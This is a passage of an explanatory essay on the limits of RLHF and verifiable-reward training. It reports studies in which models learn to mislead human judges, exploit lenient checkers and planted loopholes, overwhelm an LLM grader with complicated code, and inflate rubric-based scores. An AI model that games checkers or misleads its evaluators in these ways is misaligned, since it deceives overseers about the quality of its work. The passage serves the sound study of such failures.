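Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, think the move to language took too much for granted. The mathematics of reinforcement learning developed in control, where an engineer can define success, for example as using the least energy, and where the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. People's preferences change over time, depend on how a screen displays the options, and differ from person to person, but the reward model gives each answer one fixed number. Lambert and colleagues also deny that a model of human preferences implies a best behaviour, which a control reward usually does.

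Suppose 60 judges out of 100 strongly prefer brief answers and 40 strongly prefer detailed ones. The reward model will score brief answers about 0.4 points higher, because under the 2017 formula that gap means a 60 percent chance of being preferred. It would learn the same gap from 100 people who all mildly preferred brevity and sometimes changed their minds. A policy that maximises the score gives everybody brief answers in both cases, which is reasonable for the second group but ignores 40 people in the first.

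The criticism is a little unfair about the history, because researchers developed the method for control problems whose goals nobody had defined well, such as a comfortable handover or an elegant backflip. It is fair about the evidence, because most of the 2017 tasks had a hidden score that researchers could check the results against, and there is no such score for a poem.

Ouyang and colleagues had claimed only that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader "human values". The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Reward models trained on the choices of some contractors predicted the choices of others with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the contractors whose choices they were trained on, so the preferences were at least partly shared. But the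 contractors had all passed the same screening test, which makes them a poor sample of the public.

### Judges who can be wrong

More seriously, everyone may agree on the wrong answer. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separate the problems that better practice could solve from those that no form of RLHF can fully solve. They put careless mistakes in the first group, and in the second, people's inability to judge difficult work even with full information and plenty of time. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

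Casper and colleagues also note that the reward measures approval rather than benefit, so a model that can mislead its judges gets more reward by doing so. The same problem arose when the robot hand moved between the camera and the object, and judges thought it had grasped the object. White lines added to the scene helped those judges see depth, but no such cue helps a reader judge text on a subject they don't know.

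Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that this happens in ordinary training. Their model read a story, answered a question about it and argued for its answer. People had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. After RLHF the answers were hardly more accurate, but people accepted wrong ones about 24 percentage points more often. The increase was 18 points on programming problems.

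Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code and described serious faults in their reply, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model never received the stories. The code also cut the stories given to the model in training, and in roughly 87 percent of cases the remaining text did not contain the answer. This left the model little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

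Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups, without human judges, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Still, the 24-point figure can't be treated as a measurement of normal RLHF. It is also doubtful that the figure shows what happens when neither the model nor the reward model can determine the truth, because the newer model did not lose accuracy when they trained it on the shortened stories.

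Three studies from 2026 give a better idea of how well people judge AI systems' work, though none of them had people choose between a strong model and a stronger one:

- In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors among them. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29 percent of those off by two.
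- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On whether a reviewer's point was significant, pairs of scientists reached an agreement of only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI judges agreed with one another at 0.83 or more, but with the scientists at only 0.43 to 0.55. On whether a point was correct, AI judges and scientists agreed much better, at 0.77 to 0.86.
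- *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tested AI judges on spotting bad sources in models' answers. A judge built with experts' guidance reached 0.79 agreement with experts, on a similar scale. Two AI systems that worked out their own standards reached 0.30 and 0.03.

The last result suggests that experts still know things about quality that a capable model doesn't work out for itself. The first suggests that a developer who relies on experts to catch mistakes will miss many of them. Leike and colleagues may well be right to assume that judging is easier than doing, but people can still be bad at judging.

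### When a program can check the answer

For some tasks, developers can now train models without a human judge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and returns the reward, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), RLVR has driven the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

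Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) returns to written rewards. Like a game of Go, a mathematics problem with a known answer is easy to score even when it is hard. DeepMind's brick-stacking arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for success, but a pretrained model solves some hard problems on its first few tries, so it gets some rewards to learn from.

Reward hacking has also returned wherever the checker accepts wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) counts accepted and correct answers separately. Suppose a checker accepts 50 of a model's 100 answers, and 40 of those are right. After the model is trained further, the checker accepts 75, of which 35 are right. The reward has risen by half, but the number of correct answers has fallen, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong has risen from 20 to 53 percent.

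Normally nobody can make these counts, because they require a perfect checker, and a developer who had one would have used it for training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses tasks whose true reward a program can calculate exactly, and trains models with deliberately damaged checkers. One lenient checker led to a lower true reward than an exact checker in every repeated run, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. A second lenient checker, built differently, lowered the true reward even more.

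Other researchers plant the loopholes themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds loopholes to existing tasks, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and a program records each time an agent exploits one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does the same for command-line tasks. The counts are reliable but cover only loopholes that somebody thought of in advance.

*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a set of tests for AI agents, describes an unplanned case of an agent exploiting its reward. The researchers used the tests' checker, which was partly a language model, as a training reward. The agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed that model and made it approve wrong results. The researchers added a check on style, and the trick stopped working. Designers of robot rewards had been making similar repairs since the 1990s.

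A similar problem occurs in robotics. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs and models that check robots' behaviour, warns that once a policy has trained against a checker, the checker's previously measured accuracy no longer holds. The checker will then overestimate how much the policy has improved.

Many tasks have no checker. No program can test whether a story is good, whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, or which of two correct explanations is clearer. In Ouyang and colleagues' data from 2022, writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of what customers asked for, while classification and question answering made up about 18 percent, though people now use models for far more programming. Training a model to write better stories, letters or explanations still depends on people's preferences or a model's predictions of them.

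Questions in fields such as medicine fall between the two, because parts of a good answer can be listed. Developers write a rubric, a list of criteria such as mentioning a drug's side effects, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the scores of one grader, GPT-4o-mini, with those of a panel of other models. The grader's scores rose sharply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Among the criteria the grader newly credited, the share it credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. A stronger grader made fewer of these mistakes but still made them throughout training.
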